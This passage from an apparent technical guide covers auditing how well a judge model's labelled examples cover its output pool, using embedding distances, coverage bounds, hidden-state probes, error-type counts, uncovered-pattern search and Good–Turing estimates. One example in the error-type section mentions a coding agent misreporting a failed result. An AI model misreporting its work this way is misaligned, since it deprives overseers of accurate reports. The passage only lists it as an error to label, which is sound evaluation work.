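A single neighbour may be a fluke or have a wrong label, so some researchers average over several. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) measures the distance from a test question to a training set as the average cosine distance to the question's 100 nearest training items. Using 100 neighbours would be too many for the invented labelled set, which has only 30 document answers, because at least 70 of any document answer's neighbours would come from other tasks. Five or ten neighbours would make more sense.

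A fixed δ also treats all regions of the embedding space alike. Programs may lie close together even when they do different things, because they share a lot of syntax, whereas essays may lie far apart even when they make similar points. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem et al., 2020) proposes two measures that adapt to these differences in spacing, designed for comparing generated images with real ones. In a coverage audit, the pool replaces the real images and the labelled set replaces the generated ones.

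Around each pool output, draw a ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other pool outputs. The ball is small where the pool is crowded and large where it is sparse. The two measures are:

- coverage = the share of these balls that contain at least one labelled example
- density = the average number of balls that contain a given labelled example, divided by k

If both sets come from the same distribution, the expected density is 1. A higher value means the labelled examples are mainly in crowded parts of the pool.

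Coverage depends heavily on the relative sizes of the two sets. A ball misses the labelled set when all of the k outputs nearest to its centre come from the pool. If both sets come from the same distribution, this happens with probability of about (n_pool / (n_pool + n_labelled))^k. With 10,000 pool outputs, 600 labels and k = 5, expected coverage is 1 − (10,000/10,600)^5, or about 25%, even though the labelled set is perfectly representative. Developers can raise expected coverage to 97% by using a random sample of 600 pool outputs, or to 95% by keeping the full pool and increasing k to about 52.

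The measure detects the gap in the invented example, using 600 outputs from each set and k = 5. If the three tasks occupy separate regions and the labelled examples are typical of their tasks, expected coverage is 99% for maths, 95% for code and 68% for document questions. Overall coverage would be 92%, so anyone looking only at that figure would again miss most of the problem.

The labelled examples of a kind may also be too alike, which embeddings can reveal. DataEval's *Identify gaps in a labeled dataset*, a software tutorial that uses images, demonstrates this with a "ship" class made of 300 slightly altered copies of one photograph. On average, these copies were only 0.16 times as far from the centre of their class as images in a typical class. Another class, made of 300 blends of two car pictures, had a fairly normal spread, but almost all of it lay along one line. A separate measure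 of near-duplicates gave zero for the ship class, perhaps because it looks for pairs that are unusually close by the standard of their own class. Developers should therefore use more than one of these measures.

The tutorial also warns against judging spread from t-SNE or UMAP plots, two popular ways of drawing embeddings in two dimensions. Both rescale crowded regions, so a tight cluster of copies can look as spread out as an ordinary cluster. DataEval recommends principal component analysis, which preserves relative spread.

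### Coverage, purity and nearest-neighbour error

A labelled example covers an output if the distance between them in embedding space is at most δ. A larger δ raises coverage, but it does so by counting outputs as covered by labelled examples that resemble them less. *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this trade-off for a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each output the verdict of its closest labelled example.

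They call the ball of radius δ around an output pure if everything inside it has the same correct verdict as the output at its centre. Purity is the probability that the ball around a random output is pure. The argument assumes that each output has a single correct verdict. It has three steps:

1. A random output lies outside the covered region with probability 1 − coverage. In the worst case, the rule is wrong on all such outputs.
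2. Suppose an output lies inside the covered region and the rule gets it wrong. Its nearest labelled example is within δ and has a different verdict, so the ball around the output isn't pure. This can happen with a probability of at most 1 − purity.
3. Every error falls under one of these two cases. Adding them gives

nearest-neighbour error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

Suppose that at one δ coverage is 82% and purity is 90%. The bound is 18% + 10% = 28%. A larger δ might raise coverage to 95% but lower purity to 70%, making the bound 5% + 30% = 35%. Someone who looked only at coverage would choose the second setting, although its guarantee is weaker. The 35% bound is even slightly higher than the error rate from calling every output valid, which is one third on the invented labelled set.

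The bound applies to the nearest-neighbour rule, not to a trained judge. A judge processes the whole text, so it can distinguish outputs whose embeddings are almost identical. It can also fail on an output close to many labelled examples. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (Bae, Noh and Sutherland, 2024) argues that the bound should still give some intuition about linear classifiers, because a linear classifier and the nearest-neighbour rule agree when there is one labelled example per class and the examples are nearly at right angles to one another. A judge trained on 600 examples of two classes is far from that situation.

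Purity is also hard to estimate, because most of the pool has no verdicts. Yehuda and colleagues group their images into as many clusters as there are classes, use the clusters as stand-in labels and pick the largest δ at which at least 95% of balls are pure. A judge has two verdicts, so this method would split the pool into two clusters, probably by subject matter, such as code and everything else. The resulting purity would be weak evidence about validity.

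Human verdicts on the labelled set are a better basis for the estimate, but they make it too high. The labelled set has 600 outputs, 6% of the size of the pool, so each ball contains fewer outputs that could disagree with the one at its centre. Developers can instead use the nearest-neighbour agreement described earlier, which measures the same thing more loosely.

Bae and colleagues found that the heuristic for δ often failed and that results on a standard image dataset changed a lot with δ. They blame the sharp cut-off. An output at a distance of 0.99δ counts as fully covered, and one at 1.01δ doesn't count at all. Their alternative gives partial credit:

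generalised coverage = average over the pool of the largest exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance from the pool output to a labelled example and σ sets how quickly the credit falls. If σ equals δ, the credit at those two distances is 0.61 and 0.60. Varying σ barely changed the results in their image experiment. For an audit, the smoother version seems the better summary, although δ-coverage is easier to explain.

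### What the covering radius says about error

Some methods of choosing outputs to label try to make the covering radius as small as possible. Their justification is the core-set bound, which Sener and Savarese published in 2018. It concerns the generalisation gap, here the difference between a model's average loss on the pool and on the labelled set:

gap ≤ r × (λ₁ + λ₂ × L × C) + a sampling term

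Here r is the covering radius, L is the largest possible loss and C is the number of classes. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ limit how quickly the loss and the class probabilities can change with distance. The bound also assumes that the model has zero loss at the labelled points. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, examined when the bound is informative. A bound above L is uninformative because the gap can't exceed L.

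Let Δ be the smallest distance between two pool points with different labels. If every point has one correct label, the bound can be informative only when r is below Δ/C. Equilbey derives a tighter version that needs r to be below Δ, but then every pool point already has the same label as its nearest labelled point, so the nearest-neighbour rule would make no errors on the pool and there would be little left to learn. For a judge, Δ may be close to zero, because changing one digit can make a valid answer invalid.

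Equilbey also measured these quantities on a synthetic pool of two overlapping classes and on two pools of handwritten digits, one from MNIST. The standard greedy method for reducing the radius had to label 54% of the smaller digit pool and about 90% of the MNIST pool before r fell below Δ. On both digit pools, every bound that could be computed without the pool's labels was uninformative in every run.

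A loose bound could still be useful if a smaller covering radius went with a smaller gap, but Equilbey found that this did not hold consistently. It compared pairs of labelled sets that different methods had chosen from the same pool. On the synthetic pool and on raw MNIST pixels, the set with the smaller radius tended to have the larger gap. On the smaller digit pool, it tended to have the smaller gap once the labelled sets were large enough.

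This happens because the greedy method is sensitive to outliers, as described above. It labels isolated points to reduce the largest distance, and this can leave most of the pool further from its nearest label. On MNIST, its mean distance was larger than random sampling's. Choosing points to reduce the mean distance worked better, with higher purity and accuracy than random sampling on both image pools. It made little difference on the synthetic pool, where the classes overlap. Judge data may be more like the synthetic pool, since valid and invalid answers often look alike.

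These were small pools of simple images, with at most 148 labels, and most of the models were linear. But some results on text are similar. Rauch and colleagues used the radius-based method to choose the first examples to label in their ten text tasks, and it did worse overall than random choice. I expect developers to learn more from the mean distance or the share of the pool within δ, and to use the covering radius to detect odd outputs.

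### Making the list

Developers can use the distances to list poorly covered outputs. They should rank the pool outputs by average distance to the five or so nearest labelled examples, separately for each task because typical distances differ between tasks. They can base a cut-off on the labelled set. For instance, they might list an output if it is further from its labelled neighbours than 95% of labelled outputs in that task are from theirs. If the labelled examples include many near-duplicates, developers should remove those first, because they make the cut-off too low.

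The top of such a list often contains junk, such as empty replies, garbled text or text in a language that the embedding model handles badly. Someone should read a few dozen outputs from the top and a few dozen drawn at random from the rest. Counting how many other listed outputs lie near each one also helps, because two hundred similar outputs without a labelled neighbour matter more for average accuracy than one strange output at twice the distance. A later section covers how to choose which outputs to send to annotators.

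### When valid and invalid outputs lie close together

An output can have many labelled neighbours and still be of a kind the judge has never trained on. For example, the embedding of a proof with a wrong sign may be almost identical to that of the correct proof. If the labelled set contains only correct proofs of that type, the faulty one will appear well covered because it is close to them.

Adeola tested an 80-million-parameter embedding model on 8,327 texts. Each text came with a near-copy in which a language model had changed one fact, such as replacing a magnesium surface with a beryllium one, and with a rewrite that was supposed to keep every fact. In 99.58% of cases, the embedding model placed the altered copy closer to the original than it placed the rewrite. Average similarity to the original was 0.992 for the altered copies and 0.827 for the rewrites. The comparison is harsh because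 the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, and longer rewrites scored worse. It therefore measures sensitivity to length and style as well as insensitivity to facts.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated these effects by matching the amount of shared wording. The test set contained 80 pairs of instructions, half with the same meaning and half with opposite or conflicting meanings. Within each half, some pairs shared most of their words and others shared few. Frias compared nine embedding configurations by AUROC, the probability that a pair with the same meaning gets a higher similarity score than a pair with conflicting meanings (0.5 is chance). On pairs that shared most of their words, the two best configurations scored between 0.79 and 0.90. The configuration in a deployed product that Frias audited scored near chance.

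So some embeddings do contain information about meaning beyond wording, but an audit can't match wording in this way. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two and restate it by changing most of the words. When Frias imitated that pattern, the AUROC was zero in 13 of 18 tests, meaning every reversal was closer to the original than every faithful restatement. In the deployed product, two sentences that differed only in saying "withhold the study drug" or "administer the study drug" had a similarity of 0.96. Each cell had only ten pairs, but the direction of the results agrees with Adeola's much larger test.

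*Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports a similar difficulty on FEVER-Symmetric, which pairs factual claims with slightly edited versions with the opposite label. The paper's embedding-based method reached an AUROC of about 0.51.

Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer's study of exam solutions is closer to a judge's work, because the errors were natural and people had scored them. It covers 992 solutions to four thermodynamics problems. For every pair of solutions to the same problem, the researchers compared the similarity of the embeddings with the difference in score. The relationship was modest but consistent across nine embedding methods and all five kinds of text. Clusters of similar solutions were more alike in score than chance would produce, but they still mixed good and bad work. Purity may therefore be higher for natural errors than the minimal edits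 suggest, but still too low to infer a verdict from a neighbour.

Other tests compare an answer with a reference text instead of with labelled examples. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tried to detect answers that their source documents don't support, using a three-part score that included embedding similarity. When Sinha created the errors by swapping answers between questions, the score caught about 95% of them without flagging any correct answers. On HaluEval, a set of more plausible errors written by ChatGPT, embedding similarity alone had to flag every correct answer to catch 95% of the errors. A GPT-4o-mini judge caught 67% of the errors while flagging 7% of the correct answers, and Sinha estimates that embeddings would flag about 78% of the correct answers to catch the same share. The text therefore contained the information needed to find many of these errors, but similarity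 to the source didn't reveal it.

Some evidence points the other way. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question answering, reports an average similarity to the reference answer of 0.70 for answers a judge marked correct and 0.28 for those it marked incorrect. A clear difference is plausible because a wrong answer to a medical question often names a different disease or drug. But most outputs in a comparison pool have no reference answer, and the judge's marks may be wrong. *A novel hallucination classification framework* (2025) found that the average position of hallucinated answers was further from that of the reference answers than the average position of correct ones. Two groups can have different averages and still overlap almost completely, so this result is little help in judging individual outputs.

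I think these results support a limited use of embeddings in a coverage audit. An output's distance from the labelled examples can reveal new subjects, new types of request and gross errors. It is much less reliable for subtle errors within a familiar subject, which are often the errors developers most want a judge to catch. It can also lead annotators to work on false gaps, because a faithful answer in unfamiliar wording may lie far from every labelled example. Counting labelled examples by error type, the subject of the next section, is a partial remedy.

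### Changing the vectors

Developers can also try to make the distances more sensitive to validity, for example by fine-tuning the embedding model on examples of what should count as close. Adeola trained a model to place faithful rewrites nearer to the original than altered copies. On held-out texts, the share of cases in which it did so rose from 0.4% to 29%, so the altered copy was still closer in most cases. The training also made similarity between a summary and its source a worse predictor of human ratings of factual consistency, with the correlation falling from 0.21 to 0.02. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) proposes similar training for negation and hedging, such as the difference between "is" and "might be". Such training helps mainly with the types of alteration that developers can already list.

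Embeddings can also come from the judge itself. As a language model processes a text, it computes a hidden state, a vector of intermediate values, for every token at every layer. Developers can give the judge the task and the output, then use the hidden state at the last token as the embedding. Hidden states can contain information that a general-purpose embedding lacks. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify which capabilities a request requires. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on one model's hidden states were right 60% of the time, compared with 37% for a classifier on standard sentence embeddings. The difference was smaller on ordinary requests, at 94% against 84%.

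Some results about correctness have limited relevance to judges because they rely on a model's hidden state from before it writes an answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used this state to predict whether the code a model was about to write would pass its tests. The AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based on prompt length alone. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, made similar predictions for factual questions. A valid and an invalid answer to the same question share exactly the same pre-answer state, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

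For that, the judge has to process the answer first. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. It appends a correct or an incorrect answer to each question, takes the hidden state at the last token and trains a probe at every layer to predict correctness. It then keeps the layer that does best on a separate set of examples.

Distances may not be useful even when a probe succeeds. A probe can pick out one direction among thousands, whereas ordinary distance uses all of them, and most may reflect topic and wording. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) pairs true and false sentences that differ in one word and subtracts one hidden state from the other, which cancels what the two sentences share. This method can't be applied directly to a pool output, which has no such partner. Developers could instead measure distance only along directions that have proved useful for probing, but 600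 labels may be too few to find them reliably.

Two of the nine methods in the exam study averaged hidden states over the whole text, using language models specialised in mathematics. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer report that all nine methods showed only a modest relationship with scores. The mathematical models were not fine-tuned to grade, so a trained judge might do better.

A more serious problem is that a judge's hidden states reflect its own mistakes. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one set of probes on hidden states to predict the correct answer and another to predict the answer the model would choose. Both sets recovered some information, but the probes for the model's choice were more accurate, often above 90%. If the same holds for judges, an invalid output that the judge confidently accepts may lie among the valid ones. The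 audit would then miss some of the worst failures. Developers should use an independent embedding alongside hidden states, and should measure neighbour agreement on outputs that the judge did not train on, because it may have memorised the verdicts on its training examples.

The last option is to embed a critique, a language model's short list of an output's faults. A proof with a dropped minus sign and its corrected version have almost the same wording, but their critiques should differ a good deal. If the critic misses the error, however, its critique of the flawed proof will read like that of a valid one, and the two embeddings will lie close together. The judge's own base model will probably miss many of the errors the judge misses, so a different or stronger model is preferable as the critic, ideally with access to reference answers or tools.

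The critic also mustn't have access to the trusted verdicts. Otherwise the critiques of labelled outputs would contain information that those of pool outputs lack, and neighbour agreement would look much better than it is. A fair test compares neighbour agreement on the same labelled outputs with and without critiques. With 600 outputs and agreement near the 56% expected by chance, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a small improvement wouldn't justify writing a critique for every output in the pool.

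## Counting labelled examples by task and error type

Counts by error type can reveal gaps that embeddings miss. When annotators reject a proof with a wrong sign, they can also record "calculation slip", which lets developers count the labelled examples of that error. Developers need a list of error types first, and the counts can only show gaps in the categories on that list.

### Building the list

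In the procedure on hamel.dev, a domain expert starts without categories, marks each output pass or fail, and writes a critique that a new employee could understand. Developers then group the failed outputs by root cause and count each group. In the guide's example, 20 failed replies form four groups, and the largest contains eight replies that left out guidance the user needed. Each group needs a written definition, preferably with one borderline case that belongs and one that doesn't, so that other annotators can apply it to new outputs.

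An output can contain several errors. A coding agent with a wrong plan may edit the wrong module, fail its tests and then misreport the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording the first upstream failure, the earliest one that materially changed the run's path to success. In this example, that is the plan. If each output gets only one error type, the counts sum to the number of outputs, but they leave out errors that usually come late in a run, which a judge also has to recognise. It's safer for annotators to record every error they find and mark one as primary.

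Teams can save time by borrowing a published list of error types, but it may not fit. MAST, for example, lists 14 ways that systems of several cooperating language models fail. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares MAST with a list of 65 types drawn from the research literature and problems reported on GitHub. Of the GitHub failures, 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. A closer inspection of 50 failures found 39 that did not fit MAST, while the comparison of types had implied 33. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50, so the exact share is uncertain, but it was above half by both methods.

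Failures also differ a lot between systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) sorts the failures of three agent systems into seven types, and 12 of the 21 combinations of system and type are empty. The method in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), which derives a list from a system's own logs, produced 13 role-specific error types for a pipeline whose models had different roles and none for a simpler pipeline without such roles. Published lists are still useful as reminders. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an early in-house list that omitted failures that dominated the project's own logs, even though public lists covered related categories.

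Language models can do much of the grouping. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, collected 3,211 debates in which a group of models settled on a wrong answer. They fixed six broad categories in advance. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each failure and proposed three to eight tags for it, and the researchers clustered the tags that didn't fit to look for missing types. People then removed redundant labels. To test the resulting list of detailed types, annotators described what had gone wrong in 200 failed debates before they saw any categories, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted a type on the list. Hiding the list was a good precaution because annotators who see one may force failures into it. But the 200 debates came from the same experiments as the list, so errors from a new system might fit less well.

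Every list also depends on which failures people found. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies an agent system's production failures that no detector flagged and people discovered hours to months later. A list based only on flagged outputs would omit them. Successful outputs can contain errors too. Pitre and colleagues had 500 successful debates annotated without revealing the outcome, and 91.2% contained at least one error. If a judge has to assess reasoning as well as final answers, annotators should read some outputs with correct answers while they build the list.

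The last step is to check whether annotators apply the definitions in the same way. The usual statistic, kappa, is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. *When Errors Become Narratives* cites a kappa of 0.88 for MAST. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports only 0.62 for three annotators who each chose one primary category per failure from four categories consolidated from MAST. The two figures use different versions of kappa and different tasks, but they suggest that a team should measure its own annotators' agreement instead of relying on a published figure.

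High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which human audits repeatedly check both the judge and the annotators. Luo and Gao point out that agreement can fall while labels improve, because annotators who used to find almost no defects start to find more.

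### Defects in a transaction agent

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) lists defects in an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Reviewers read whole simulated conversations, including the agent's tool calls, and recorded a defect only if it recurred. They confirmed 30. The table shows some of them, with the study's rating of how well the agent's built-in judge caught each.

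| Defect | What a reader needs to spot it | Caught by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic | One turn | Medium |
| Reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| Wrong price or total | One turn and the cart data | Low |
| Phantom item in the cart | Several turns | Low |
| Mishandled confirmation of an order | Several turns | Very low |
| Agent still escalating after "nevermind" | Whole session | Almost none |
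| Agent loses track of what "confirm" refers to | Whole session | Almost none |

These are ratings, and the study's measured figures are only for whole batches of conversations. In one batch, the automated checks caught 2 of 9 recurring defects. In another batch of 100 conversations, they flagged nothing, although reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

The zero is weak evidence about what the judge could detect, because the check that passed or failed each conversation ignored the judge's scores and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, while half of the 30 defects concerned other things, such as keeping track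 of the cart or handling allergies safely. In one conversation, the customer mentioned a dairy allergy and asked to confirm the order anyway, and the judge scored this under brand voice too.

A count by category would have hidden these gaps. The log of failures the judge captured had 74 entries: 43 under brand voice, 28 under intent and 3 under personalisation. Developers who used it as a labelled set would conclude that brand voice had the best coverage, although some of those 43 entries were failures to handle a confirmation. Someone should read a sample of the outputs behind a large count before trusting it. They should also read through a growing "other" category, because it may contain several types that should have their own names.

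Annotators miss defects as well. Two of them independently labelled 80 of the conversations and agreed in 90% of cases on whether a defect was present. Since most conversations had no defect, chance alone would have produced 74% agreement, so kappa was (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61. One annotator flagged 15 conversations and the other 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. With a single annotator per output, counts by error type are likely to be too low, especially for defects that take several turns to notice.

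### Error types in unlabelled outputs

Developers can usually read the task from the log of an unlabelled output, but they can't know the error type until someone has found the error. In the hypothetical example from the first section, the labelled set contains four invented sources, but the developers don't know how many the pool contains. They therefore can't tell whether this type of error is rare or whether annotators have read too few document answers.

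Task counts help a little in estimating how common each error type is in the pool. If 4 of 30 labelled document answers contain an invented source, about 267 of the 2,000 document answers in the pool should contain one. Repeating this calculation for every task and error type gives about 3,333 invalid outputs in the pool. Invented sources would then account for 8% of the invalid outputs in the pool, compared with 2% of those in the labelled set. This estimate assumes that the labelled outputs are typical of their tasks. It also depends on only four examples of invented sources, and the 95% interval for 4 in 30 runs from about 4% to 31%.

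A more direct approach is to label a random sample from the pool. This estimates the proportions in the pool without bias, apart from annotators' mistakes, but a sample of a few hundred outputs will often contain no instances of a rare error. Developers who use this sample to decide what to label next also need a separate random sample for testing.

Alternatively, a language model can propose an error type for every output in the pool. This is cheap and may turn up examples of rare types, but the proposals have their own biases. Pitre and colleagues' automatic labels matched human ones fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.84 for detailed types (F1 accounts for both missed and false labels, and 1 is perfect). However, the model labelled debates that had ended in a wrong answer. In an unlabelled pool, it must first determine whether an output is invalid, and it may miss the same subtle errors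 as the judge.

False alarms can also swamp a rare type. Suppose a type occurs in 1% of 10,000 outputs, and the model flags 80% of those and 3% of the rest. It will flag 80 real cases and 297 false ones, so the type will appear to make up 3.8% of the pool. Zhang and colleagues describe a standard correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of other outputs that it leaves unflagged. The formula gives (0.0377 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 1%. But if developers estimate specificity at 96.5% instead of 97%, the result drops to 0.35%. They would need thousands of human verdicts to measure specificity that precisely. The correction is also useless if the model flags nothing, as happened with the ordering agent's pass/fail check.

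Random labelling is therefore better for estimating how common a type is, and model proposals are better for finding candidates for annotators to check. A human should confirm each proposal before it counts towards coverage.

### Uncovered patterns

Counts by task and counts by error type can both look adequate while a combination of the two is missing. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, developed a way to search for such combinations. Their definitions are:

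- A pattern fixes the value of some attributes and leaves the others open, for example "code, any error type" or "code, misread question".
- The coverage of a pattern is the number of examples that match it. (This is a count, unlike the share of a pool that coverage means elsewhere.)
- A pattern is uncovered if its count is below a chosen threshold.
- A parent of a pattern is the same pattern with one more attribute left open.
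- A maximal uncovered pattern is an uncovered pattern whose parents are all covered.

The last definition keeps the list short. If the labelled set has too few invented sources overall, it must also have too few in each task, so the list doesn't need a separate entry for each one.

In the invented example, three tasks and four error types give (3 + 1) × (4 + 1) = 20 patterns, because each attribute can also be left open. With a threshold of 10 invalid outputs, eight patterns are uncovered and five of these are maximal:

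| Maximal uncovered pattern | Labelled examples |
|---|---|
| Invented source, any task | 4 |
| Misread question, code | 8 |
| Calculation slip, document questions | 2 |
| Unsupported step, document questions | 3 |
| Misread question, document questions | 1 |

The other three are invented sources in maths, in code and in document questions, all of which fall under the first row.

The number of maximal patterns is a poor measure of how bad the gaps are. Document questions have ten invalid examples, exactly the threshold. If developers raise the threshold to 11, document questions as a whole become uncovered. The number of uncovered patterns then rises from eight to nine, but the number of maximal ones falls from five to three, because one broad gap replaces three narrow ones.

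These counts leave out the 400 valid outputs, which have no error type. The judge also needs valid examples that resemble each error. If every labelled answer with an unusual citation is invalid, the judge may learn to reject unusual citations. To prevent this, annotators can tag valid outputs with the relevant feature, such as "cites a source correctly", so that developers can count those too.

#### Why the search becomes expensive

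Each new attribute multiplies the number of patterns by one more than its number of values. Adding five languages, four model versions and three length bands to the example would increase the 20 patterns to 2,400. Ten attributes with five values each would give about 60 million patterns.

In the worst case even the list of maximal patterns is enormous. Asudeh and colleagues construct a dataset with as many records as yes/no attributes, in which each record has "yes" for one attribute and no two records share it. Take 20 records and a threshold of 11. A pattern that fixes ten attributes at "no" excludes ten records and matches the other ten, so it is uncovered. Each of its parents fixes nine and matches 11, so it is covered. Every choice of ten attributes therefore gives a maximal pattern, and there are 184,756 such choices. (The paper's proof puts the total above 2 to the power of the number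 of attributes, here about a million. That is too high, but growth is still exponential.)

Real data are usually easier. If a pattern is uncovered, every more specific version of it is uncovered too, so an algorithm can skip large parts of the search. The fastest algorithm in the paper moves from general patterns to specific ones until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then works back to a maximal one. It can then skip every pattern that is more general or more specific than that one. On a million AirBnB listings, it handled 17 attributes in under two minutes. Limited to patterns that fix one or two attributes, it handled 35 attributes in about ten seconds.

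For a labelled set of a few hundred outputs, the larger problem is having too many gaps to act on. With 1,000 listings, 13 attributes and a threshold of 50, Asudeh and colleagues found several thousand maximal patterns, of which only one fixed a single attribute and fewer than 40 fixed two. Limiting an audit to one or two attributes at a time is therefore a sensible default.

#### Choosing what to collect

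Asudeh and colleagues ask developers to choose the maximum number of attributes a pattern can fix and still require coverage. If each task and each error type must reach the threshold on its own, the hypothetical labelled set needs six more outputs with invented sources. If every pair of task and error type must reach it, the set needs 52 more outputs: 2 code outputs that misread the question, 30 invalid document answers spread over the four error types, and 10 outputs with invented sources in each of maths and code.

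An expert should first remove combinations of task and error type that can't occur or don't matter. If the maths problems never call for sources, the developers might drop the combination of maths and invented sources and save ten labels, although a proof could still cite a theorem that doesn't exist.

With more attributes, one output can fill several gaps. A document answer in French with an invented source counts towards "document question, invented source", "document question, French" and "invented source, French". Finding the smallest set of combinations that fills every gap is computationally hard, so Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy method. It picks the combination that fills the most remaining gaps, removes those gaps from the list and repeats. Developers still have to work out how many examples of each chosen combination they need.

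Asudeh and colleagues count attributes such as age and sex, which are visible before anyone collects a record, and they leave the label out of the count. Their method is hard to extend to error types in practice, because nobody can request nine document answers that misread the question. One of the 30 labelled document answers has this error. At that rate, annotators would have to read about 270 more to find nine. But one case in 30 is compatible with a rate from about 0.1% to 17%, so the true number could be around 50 or over 10,000. The list of patterns is therefore better used as a set of search priorities than as a labelling order of known size.

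### Error types not yet on the list

No count can reveal an error type that nobody has named. It is possible, however, to estimate how often such types occur. Suppose annotators sort 200 randomly drawn invalid outputs into types, and 12 of the types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

share of unseen types ≈ types seen exactly once / outputs examined = 12 / 200 = 6%

so about 6% of further invalid outputs should belong to a type that is not yet on the list.

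To see why, imagine setting aside one of the 200 outputs at random. Its type is absent from the other 199 only if that type occurred once, which has a 12 in 200 chance. The next invalid output is compared with all 200 instead of 199, so the chance that its type is new is about the same.

The estimate is rough at this sample size. If f₁ types occur once and f₂ occur twice among n outputs, a common approximation for its standard error is

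√(f₁ × (1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂) / n

If five types occur twice, this gives about 2.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.5% to 10.5%.

The calculation assumes that the 200 outputs are independent random draws from the invalid outputs in the pool, and that future outputs will come from the same mix. If annotators chose outputs because they looked unusual, the sample would usually contain too many rare error types and the estimate would be too high. A new model version could introduce error types at a rate that the old sample can't predict. The estimate also covers only the kinds of failure that annotators can detect.

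The estimate also depends on how finely the error types are divided. Splitting a type into many narrow ones creates more types that occur only once, and merging types leaves fewer. A coarse list can therefore be misleading. In the invented labelled set, all four types occur at least four times, so the formula gives 0%. The set's 200 invalid outputs are also not a random sample from the pool, since 70% are maths answers. A better approach is to draw a random sample, group the annotators' critiques into specific faults and apply the formula to those.

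The guide on hamel.dev suggests a simpler method of starting with about 30 examples and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear. If 30 invalid outputs in a row contain no new type, unseen types could still make up nearly 10% of invalid outputs at 95% confidence. That figure is slightly too low if labelling stops at the first such run. The method is reasonable for making a first list of failure types but too weak to support a claim that the list is complete. Neither method can show whether the unseen share consists of one fairly common type or dozens of very rare ones, or how much harm the unseen types would do.

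### Setting the threshold

The threshold of 10 in the example is arbitrary. Asudeh and colleagues cite a survey-sampling rule of 20 to 50 people in each minor subgroup, and they suggest about 30. They also tested how adding training examples affected a classifier that predicted reoffending. When the training data included no Hispanic women, the classifier's accuracy on that group was below 50%. Accuracy on the group rose as the researchers added up to 80 Hispanic women, with gains slowing at around 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%. The test group contained only 20 women, so each prediction changed the measured accuracy by five percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that overall accuracy can hide a classifier's failure on a subgroup, but it gives little support for using 30 or 40 as a threshold for judges.

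Difficulty is one reason to vary the threshold. Developers can measure it for strata that already have many labels by training the judge on 10, 20, 40 and 80 examples of a type and checking where accuracy on held-out examples levels off. In Rolf and colleagues' model of group error, the part that depends on the group's own examples shrinks as n_g^(−p), where n_g is the number of those examples. Halving that part takes 2^(1/p) times as many examples, or 4 times as many at p = 0.5, 16 times at p = 0.25 and about 1,000 times at p = 0.1. If accuracy on a type hardly improves between 20 and 80 examples, a higher threshold will be expensive and may achieve little. Giving the judge a reference answer or the source document may help more.

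The number of examples required can also vary with the harm a missed error would do. One participant in the user study *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) wanted a separate failure tolerance for each criterion, because some could occasionally fail and others "must absolutely pass". For the hypothetical judge, developers might require 50 invented sources but only 10 calculation slips per task. High stakes also call for more test examples, because a judge that catches ten errors out of ten could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%.

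Using different thresholds for general and specific patterns complicates the search for maximal patterns. Suppose the labelled set needs 50 examples of invented sources overall but only 10 in each task. If it has 20 in total, including 12 in document questions, the general pattern is uncovered while the specific one is covered. The algorithms are based on the assumption that this can't happen, so they would skip the specific pattern without counting it. With a few dozen patterns, developers can count every one instead.

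### When annotators change their criteria

A count of labelled examples is meaningful only if the labels follow the same criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* examined how nine people used EvalGen, a tool that chooses automatic checks by comparing them with a person's grades. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

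The paper calls this criteria drift and suggests asking people to regrade outputs after a change. According to the paper, more time probably wouldn't settle the criteria, because participants adapted them to the outputs they were reading. A new model version could therefore cause another round of changes.

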